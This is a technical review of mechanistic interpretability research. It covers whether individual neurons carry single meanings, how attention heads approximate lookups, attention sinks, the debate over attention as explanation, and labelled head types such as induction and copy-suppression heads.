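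Researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the right and wrong verbs' scores. They then replaced the activations of all but the neurons with the largest estimated contributions with averages, and measured how much of the gap remained on 40 new pairs. They also did the reverse, removing the top neurons to see whether the gap disappeared.

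About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. A neuron that matters at two token positions is counted twice in the 200. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

Earlier studies had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured the MLP layer's output, which combines the neurons' output vectors, rather than the neurons' activations. A single number in that output is no more likely to be meaningful than an arbitrary number in the residual stream. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

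The rest of the difference came from how researchers estimate a neuron's contribution. The usual method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients at several points between two activations, much like the search for knowledge neurons, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP instead, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants for a given input and needs only one pass. They used this approximation only to choose the neurons, and ran the final tests on the original model.

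This is good causal evidence, but for a narrow task. The test sentences followed the same templates as the ones used to find the circuit. A small circuit also doesn't imply that each of its neurons has one meaning. A neuron that helps with plural subjects might also respond to HTTP requests, which did not appear in the experiment.

A second experiment looked at what the neurons mean. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, the researchers found 257 with a substantial effect on the answer. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer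 in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

By changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals.

The descriptions of individual neurons fit less well than the group names. One neuron in the "Dallas" group is described as mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as about words ending in "un". These neurons may help with Dallas and Austin here, but nobody could have predicted that from their descriptions alone. The 23 neurons are also the easiest to understand of the 257, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

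### One main job

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. Another 7% or so do two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

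A pole is one sign of a gated neuron's activation. A neuron that responded to tennis when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two poles with one meaning each. Shabalin and Piotrowski also split gated neurons this way, which is sensible, but in 2020 most people would have called the tennis and tax law neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Keeping the size and training data the same but adding newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. All of them were broadly interpretable, although the smaller ones should be harder to interpret if a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share them. The small versions had coarser neurons, such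 as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

This is strong evidence that superposition did not make InceptionV1 messy. It also goes against a prediction by Bricken and colleagues, who had tried to train models without superposition and concluded that the standard training loss favours polysemantic neurons whatever the architecture. But their conclusion was about language models, which have to distinguish far more things than an image classifier does.

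*Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its information over several dog detectors. The idea was that later neurons could recover the car from that combination. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts during training to respond to offshoots of what it already detects. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each pattern is related to the one before it, so the neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture. But "iy" and "do it yourself" have no more in common than cats and cars do, and predicting when the neuron will be active still requires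 knowing all the offshoots.

Cammarata attaches many caveats to the 90% figure. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Imperfect tools can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. An automatic tool assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool couldn't identify this because it used only earlier words. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

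Any such percentage also needs a baseline from random directions, where Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found themes just as easily.

### Predicting activations from descriptions

A stricter test is whether someone can use a description of a neuron to predict what it will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (its MLP layers are divided into experts).

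They first checked whether strong activations are the ones that matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, which is small for a change that removes more than nine-tenths of the activations. If the average loss were 2.0, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability of the correct next token would typically fall by about 6%.

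Tigges and colleagues next studied each neuron's function by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping these patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. The researchers still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

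Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model that had only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the other passages were random text.
- A simulator used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. In passages where the neuron is highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of what it was possible to repair.
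- A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive because it comes from text that nobody had used to find the description. It shows that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, although other things might activate it too.

The 95% figure is less informative than it sounds. Bricken and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that a test against random text mostly measures whether one can tell a neuron's strong activations from zero. An explanation can also leave out a lot and still score well on such a test. Suppose 95% of a neuron's firings are on passages about Colorado and 5% are on passages about tornadoes, and the judge sees equal numbers of firing and random passages. A judge told only about Colorado can still get 97.5% right. A harder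 test would replace the random passages with ones about Utah or about bad weather in Kansas.

### What activates a neuron and what it writes

A neuron can be polysemantic in the texts that activate it or in what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers gave up on neurons largely because they looked only at the activating texts.

The "John" neuron is polysemantic when judged by what activates it, but has one simple function when judged by what it writes. Even its output must be read carefully, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so "John" is at the bottom of its output vector's ranking.

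The better view depends on the purpose. An engineer can predict from the neuron's output that ablating it will make "John" less likely. The output is little help for a monitor meant to detect discussion of hacking tools, because the same neuron is also active when the text is about the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older findings, which concern a neuron's responses across different inputs. The neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cats in some pictures and to cars in others, and a neuron could do this all the time without ever contributing two concepts at once. The low rate makes a particular output easier to explain, since each neuron involved will usually be contributing only one concept. It doesn't measure how many different concepts a neuron contributes over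 a million outputs.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If the same vector meant one thing in layer 5 and something else in layer 25, researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer. This consistency makes it easier to compare neurons from different parts of a model, and to treat each one as a "context-gated steering vector", their companion study's term for a fixed push that the model applies only in certain contexts.

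### How many neurons a model needs

The Goodfire sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the analysis to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token, rather than fixing the number of neurons and measuring the loss.

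In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
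| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Which of the two trends matters depends on the question. The falling share suggests that larger models divide computation more finely. But a complete explanation of one prediction requires examining all the remaining neurons, and 286,000 is far too many for a person to examine, even if each has a perfect label.

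This result is consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons, which only had to preserve the gap between two forms of a verb, with average activations used everywhere else. Here, the model has to predict every token in ordinary text almost as well as before, with the missing neurons set to zero. A researcher with a narrow question may need only a few hundred neurons.

The share also depends on which neurons one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts it chooses for each token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If its neurons count as kept, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, including those in the shared expert, 12% were enough to stay within the 2.9%.

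A more serious objection is that sorting tokens into experts can itself make neurons look selective. If the model sends most tokens about chemistry to one expert, almost any neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in chemistry, because it rarely receives anything else. To test this, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items, instead of the model's own router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as they had within the experts. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from the sorting.

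It isn't clear that this explanation applies to the Goodfire results. The study has not yet repeated the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The explanation also can't account for Cammarata's 90%, since Qwen3-32B is a dense model with no router.

### Weak activations and unusual text

The evidence that neurons have one meaning comes largely from strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and descriptions fit more precisely as activations get stronger. The descriptions are less well supported for most of the remaining 94% of activations.

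Bricken and colleagues found that even their SAE features fit their interpretations better at high activations than at low ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* offers one reason this happens in neurons. It finds that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept are consistently polysemantic, but that different concepts tend to produce activations in different ranges, with little overlap. A hypothetical neuron might reach 8 on one topic and 3 on another. Anyone who looks only at its highest activations will see a single meaning, which is accurate for that range.

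The weakest 92.2% of activations matter little for average loss, since removing them increases it by only 2.9% on ordinary text. But that average could reflect a slight increase everywhere, or almost no change on most tokens and a serious failure on a few. The difference matters a lot to someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

The choice of text matters for the strong activations as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post recommends tests on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to trigger strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. It also suggests checking whether the explanation of a neuron is more informative about the model's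 behaviour than the simple baseline of reading the prompt.

### Facts and definitions

Annotators agree on which texts activate the Titanic neuron but may disagree on how many meanings it has. One may count the ship, other voyages and steam engines as a single theme, while another counts three. Further experiments on the neuron won't settle this, because the annotators disagree about what counts as one meaning. For the same reason, experiments won't settle whether to count poles or whole neurons, or whether a neuron's meaning lies in what activates it or in what it writes.

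Cammarata doesn't think much depends on such choices, and cares more about the factual question of why concepts share a neuron. If training puts unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, two copies of a model trained from different random seeds should mix different concepts. If neurons extend from one concept to related ones, the mixtures should make similar sense in both copies, and researchers should be able to watch neurons add the related concepts during training.

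Other open factual questions are whether the router explains the selectivity of neurons in Goodfire's model, whether weak activations matter for rare behaviour, and whether the descriptions work on gibberish and system prompts.

It is also unclear how much neurons have really improved since 2023. The median score of 0 came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, a rubric, and examples at every activation strength. The 90% came from a much larger model, better tools, poles instead of neurons, and more lenient scoring of related meanings. Scoring Qwen3-32B with the old rubric, or applying the new methods to the old model, would help separate the effects of these differences. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

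*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a way to make such results comparable. It attributes the decline of neuron reading partly to missing thresholds and to findings that didn't carry over from one study to the next. It argues that, to count as a measurement, a reading should specify the population of inputs, the unit, the resolution, and the conditions under which anyone may use it. "This neuron detects Colorado" would become something like "in English news articles, when this neuron's activation is above 4, the passage mentions Colorado 93% of the time" (the numbers are invented). Someone with a different idea of what one meaning is can check a claim in this form.

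## Attention heads as lookups

In the lookup account, an attention head searches the earlier text for the position whose key matches its query, and fetches content from there.

An attention head is a soft lookup that returns an average of everything it can read, weighted so that better matches count for more. Looking up a name in a phone book gives one entry, or none if the name isn't there. A head can do neither exactly, because its softmax weights are all positive and add up to one, so it returns a mixture even when nothing matches. How closely it resembles a phone book depends on the scores, which training determines.

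### The same match in a longer text

Suppose the matching position has a score of 4 and 99 other positions have a score of 0. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the match gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 99 \times e^0} = \frac{54.6}{153.6} \approx 0.36$$

With 99 other positions that don't match the query, nearly two-thirds of the attention weight goes to them. With the same query and matching key, the match would get 0.86 of the weight if there were nine other positions and 0.05 if there were 999. A researcher who studied this head on ten-word sentences would call it a lookup, though on long articles it might seem to average the text.

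To keep half the weight against $N$ positions with a score of 0, the match needs a score of $\ln N$. That is 4.6 for 99 positions, 6.9 for 999 and 11.5 for 100,000. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that no ordinary transformer can keep this up forever. Its scores stay within fixed bounds, so every weight must shrink towards zero as the text grows. If $\delta$ is the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores, no position among $n$ can get more than

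$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average gap across Gemma 2B's heads was 5.69. A head with that gap can't give any single token more than about 7% of its attention weight. But the largest gap was 14.78, which would allow more than 99%, so some heads could still act as sharp lookups at this length.

The proof doesn't establish how long a text has to be before this causes errors. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked small models for the code. When the rest of the text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of similar statements about various nouns, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements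 that gave the river a different code.

The softmax formula can account for both results. If 999 irrelevant positions score −4 instead of 0, the match with a score of 4 keeps 75% of the weight. If one of those positions also scores 4, the match's share drops to 43%. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the weight on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the right answer's probability fell, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu measured the weights without changing them, so the experiment doesn't establish that the loss of attention caused the errors.

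A lookup can succeed even when the match gets a low attention weight. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes four heads that give only 14% to 27% of their weight to the first mention of a codeword, which is still 42 to 95 times the weight they give a typical other position. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a head's value matrix can also cancel the contributions of irrelevant positions. In that case, a head with a weight of 0.05 on the match writes a weak but clean copy of the match's content, which later layers may be able to use.

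### What a weight leaves out

A position's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its transformed vector. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token, whose transformed vector has a length of 0.1, and 0.1 to a name whose transformed vector has a length of 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the name contributes one of length 0.5. The name contributes over five times as much as the first token, but someone looking only at the attention weights would think the head ignores it.

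*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that heads' output-value matrices also distinguish between ordinary words, writing those with specific meanings, such as "Newton", more strongly than vaguer ones, such as "he". A head can therefore give two words equal weight but move more information from one than from the other.

The extreme case is the attention sink, a token that receives a large weight although the head takes little information from it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models. A common explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to one even when no token is relevant, and weight on a token with a small value vector changes the head's output least.

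Developers can also build in a way to return almost nothing. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes adding a learned constant, written here as $c$, to the softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{c} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

With $c = 7$ and 100 positions that all score 0, the weights add up to 0.08. If one of the positions scores 10 instead, that position gets a weight of 0.95. This head is closer to a lookup, because it can return a small output when there is no match.

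Ordinary sinks have some effect on the output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of multimodal models, finds that the sinks' value vectors are small but not redundant. Since most positions attend strongly to the sink, it adds a similar vector to all of them, and rotating heads' outputs towards that vector improved the models' performance. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes the representation at the first position as semantically vacuous. Both findings can hold if the sink adds a constant vector that affects the output but carries no information about the particular text.

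### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before researchers knew much about attention sinks, many papers highlighted the words with the highest attention weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice, mostly on BiLSTMs. These older networks read a text in both directions, one word at a time, and then combine the results with a single attention layer.

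If attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure averaged only 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Different weights should also lead to different predictions. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction hardly changed.

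Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They also used both sets of weights in a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, but on one medical dataset it did equally well with both.

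"Attention is not not Explanation" found that some tasks barely needed attention. On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight lowered the score by less than 0.01. The paper concluded that attention can offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

Part of the disagreement arises because each attention weight applies to a vector that can carry information about several words. A BiLSTM's vector for "was" contains information about the words around it, possibly including "waste", so a network can attend to a different word and still read much of the same information. Jain and Wallace's own results fit this explanation, since the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that encodes each word separately. Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, so the same caution applies to them, although neither paper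 tested them.

The argument from alternative weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method to question answering and inference, but could not produce different weights on those tasks. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers moved on to removing heads and measuring the effect. In one such study, Michel and colleagues found that most heads could be removed individually with little effect on performance.

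### A census of 1,024 heads

Examples of tidy attention patterns don't show how common such patterns are. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) therefore measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels. Oskin sorted each head's attention weight into 12 operations according to where it fell, such as on the previous token or on an earlier occurrence of the current token.

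About 60% of all the weight fell on sinks. Oskin used a broad definition, which included newlines and the first 64 positions of every passage. The rest was divided as follows:

| Where the weight fell | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and other function tokens further back | 17.3% |
| Earlier matches for the current token, and tokens next to them | 5.9% |
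| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |

Few heads specialised in one operation. For the median head, the best-fitting operation covered only 23% of the non-sink weight. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

This is strong evidence against labelling most heads by a single position, such as "the head that attends to the previous token". It is weaker evidence against lookups by content, because the census mostly sorted weight by distance. A head that always attends to the subject of the current verb performs a clean lookup, but it would look diffuse in the census because the subject might be two tokens back in one sentence and 70 in another. The results also depend on the choice of categories. When Oskin merged the 12 operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local readers.

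The census also supports the idea that putting weight on sinks lets a head do nothing. The median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks for 3.8% of queries, and a quarter of the heads did so for more than 22.6%. Oskin then spread the weight that heads had placed on sinks evenly over the last 64 tokens, so that the heads attended to ordinary text instead. In both layers tested, this did more damage than removing the heads' output.

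### Computations spread across several heads

A head might also look diffuse because it performs only part of a computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The researchers split the weight matrices into many simple pieces, instead of using heads as the units, and trained these pieces so that the model would need as few as possible on any one text.

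In the second attention layer, every piece of the query and key matrices spanned more than one head. One head would normally count as a previous-token head because it gives the previous token about 60% of its attention on average. But when the researchers removed one piece of the query matrix, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The same piece also interacts with a key piece that is active on punctuation and newlines, which directs attention to earlier sentence and clause boundaries in most of the heads. The heads therefore share computations, and each takes part in several.

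These heads seem to read largely different information from the previous token. A single head can read only a small part of the residual stream, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that using several heads may let the layer carry more of that information. The evidence that the heads read different information is weak, because the differences between them were close to what chance would produce.

There is some evidence of the same thing in a larger model. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which could move information through its own combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They describe these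 results as preliminary. If the results hold, one head's weights can look vague even when the layer as a whole performs a precise lookup.

### Why a head attended where it did

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not which property of the text produced the match. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the scores to find out. They first use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, to describe the vectors at the two positions. Suppose feature $a$ has strength $f_a$ at the current position, feature $b$ has strength $g_b$ at the earlier one, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are their directions. Leaving out scaling, constant terms and whatever the autoencoders miss, the score is

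$$s = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, (d_a W_Q)(d_b W_K)^\top$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so a researcher can list the pairs that raised or lowered the score most.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward respond partly to names in general and partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They suspect that they had to change so many heads because others compensate. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

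This is good causal evidence for a lookup by content. The same method also reveals heads that fit the account less well. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others attend if they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The heads turn the match or mismatch between the two positions into a signal that the statement is plausible or wrong, which is more like testing a claim than retrieving information about bananas.

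Some attention doesn't depend on a match at all. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits a head's queries and keys into their averages, $\bar q$ and $\bar k$, and whatever is specific to each token, $q'$ and $k'$. The score is then

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k' + q' \cdot \bar k + q' \cdot k'$$

The first term captures a preference for certain distances, such as the last few tokens. The second favours certain tokens whatever the query is. If we ignore the effect of distance, the third is the same for every key, so it cancels out in the softmax. Only the last term measures how well a particular query matches a particular key. A head dominated by the second term could consistently attend to names without matching them to the query, which would not be a lookup.

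Even a full list of feature pairs can be hard to summarise. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the number of pairs can grow with the square of the number of features, and that the features that produce a match may differ from those the head then moves. Kamath and colleagues add that their method explains each score separately. The weight on one position also depends on the scores of all the other positions, which researchers still have to examine by hand.

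### Heads that do look things up

The lookup account is most accurate for a small group of heads that copy from earlier text. *DySCO* (2026) describes retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues discovered and which make up less than 5% of a model's heads. As the model produces a token, these heads concentrate their attention on an earlier occurrence of that token.

Oskin found similar heads in Mistral-7B and tested whether their attention helps predict the model's output. The test used a simple rule, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current word that these heads attend to and predicts whatever followed it. On novels that Oskin had not used to choose the heads, adding this rule to a basic forecast raised agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. The best rule that selected the occurrence from the text alone added just under one point. The heads often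 attended to an occurrence in the same scene, even when the words before it were different. Oskin didn't ablate these heads, so the causal claim remains untested for them.

Over long distances, lookups seem to depend on the exact word. When a question named an item 32,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten, even though the text contained three similar items. When the question only described the item, models did just as well if it was about 1,000 tokens back. At 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, the models, including one with 70 billion parameters, succeeded at most 16% of the time. A model asked about "the pet" would therefore probably miss a distant passage about "the cat". A developer who puts a safety instruction at the start of a very long document can't assume that the model will find it when a later request describes the same danger in different words.

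## Attention heads labelled by the task they do

Retrieval heads are one of many named types of attention head. Researchers usually choose a task, find the heads that matter for it, and name those heads after the task. Cho and colleagues object that this has produced an ever-growing dictionary that doesn't explain how its entries are related. The names can also lead people to believe more than the experiments established. A head that copies names in a test about names might do something else on most other text, or the model might still do the task without it.

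### The induction head

The best-known label belongs to heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues discovered such heads in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Suppose a text mentions a "neural network" and later reaches the word "neural" again. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, describe how two heads in successive layers predict "network":

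1. At "network", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and adds a transformed copy of "neural" to the vector. This copy is a tag meaning that the token before this one was "neural".
2. At the second "neural", the induction head in the next layer has a query that matches this tag, so it attends to "network".
3. The induction head copies "network" from there and raises its score.

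In Wang and Sato's idealised version, each token $k$ has a vector $e_k$ of length one, all nearly perpendicular to each other, and the matrix $\Phi$ turns a token's vector into its tag. The induction head at position $i$ then gives position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (e_k \cdot x_i)\,(\Phi e_k \cdot x_j)$$

At the second "neural", the first factor is 1 for "neural" and about 0 for every other token. The second factor is 1 only where the vector includes the tag for "neural". So the score is about 1 at "network" and 0 elsewhere.

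Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads drive in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text without any change to its parameters. They measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, this measure improved abruptly during the short window of training in which induction heads formed, and removing the heads made it worse. No scheduled change in the training settings fell in that window, and some of the small models went through the same change when trained on different data. A model also made a mistake that the account predicts, which is especially convincing evidence. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, it became worse at predicting a token when the word before it had appeared earlier with a different continuation.

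Timing alone is weak evidence, since many things change at once during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) separates these changes in a minimal model that 19 numbers can describe. Three of these numbers grew larger than the rest, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, training went much the same way, and the head emerged slightly sooner. In that model, at least, the induction head alone explains the improvement.

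### Exact and fuzzy matches

To find induction heads, researchers usually give a model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. A head's induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. The score measures where the head attends on this artificial text, but not what it copies or how it behaves on other text.

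In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that do something like induction. The induction score detects these heads poorly, even when calculated on ordinary text. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. When the researchers split the attention score into pairs of features, the top pair matched an "ee" sound at the end of a line with a line break after the same sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

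The label describes the copying well in these cases, but "the same token" has to become "a similar token". Someone who knows only that a head does induction can't predict in what respect the tokens will be similar.

### Completing a name

A narrow task can also produce a misleading label. In the indirect object identification task, a model must complete a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Duplicate-token heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice, and later heads called name movers copy the other name to the output. But a few heads, now known as negative name movers, consistently lowered the score of the right name.

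Training seems unlikely to have produced heads whose job is to get names wrong, so McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one head that seemed to do this, head 7 in layer 10, on a large sample of web text like GPT-2's training data. They found that it lowers the score of a token that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared before in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its score, which helps make "war" the top prediction. In the name task, the name movers copy "John", so the head lowers the score of "John" too, but not enough to change the answer.

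The weights fit this description. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes the head lower that token's score enough to place it among the ten scores lowered most. For 95.7% of tokens, a query built from the prediction of the token matches that token's key better than any other key.

To find out how much of the head's effect they had explained, McDougall and colleagues replaced it with a stripped-down version. At each position, this version keeps only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next. From each of these, it keeps only the part that lowers that token's own score. If $D$ is the average change in the model's predictions, measured as a KL divergence, the share explained is

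$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped-down}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

For instance, if removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100, the stripped-down version would change them by only about 0.023. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the share was 88.1%.

Few accounts of a head have passed a test this broad, because most tests use a single template and this one used ordinary web text. But the stripped-down version still uses the head's real attention weights, so the 76.9% doesn't measure whether anyone can predict when the head will act or how strongly. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict this. The figure also excludes the head's influence on later layers, although most of the head's effect on the loss came from what it adds directly to the output.

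The same head lowers the score of "B" after "A B ... A", the reverse of induction, more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. Researchers who used only the name task could have given it a different label from those who used only repeated random tokens, and both labels would have described special cases of copy suppression.

### Heads with several jobs

Copy suppression unites behaviours that had looked separate, but other heads do things that seem to have nothing in common. *Successor Heads* (Gould et al., 2023) studies heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "second" after "first". One of these heads also promotes acronyms of earlier words and sometimes copies an earlier token. The label "successor head" is correct, and the head is necessary for continuing numbered lists, but removing it to stop a model counting would also interfere with acronyms.

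Earlier work had identified an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that the head has two other behaviours on ordinary text. When the tokenizer splits a long word into pieces, such as "interpret" and "ability", the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" for 1776. The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour, which suggests that these are three different jobs rather than a single job that researchers have failed to recognise.

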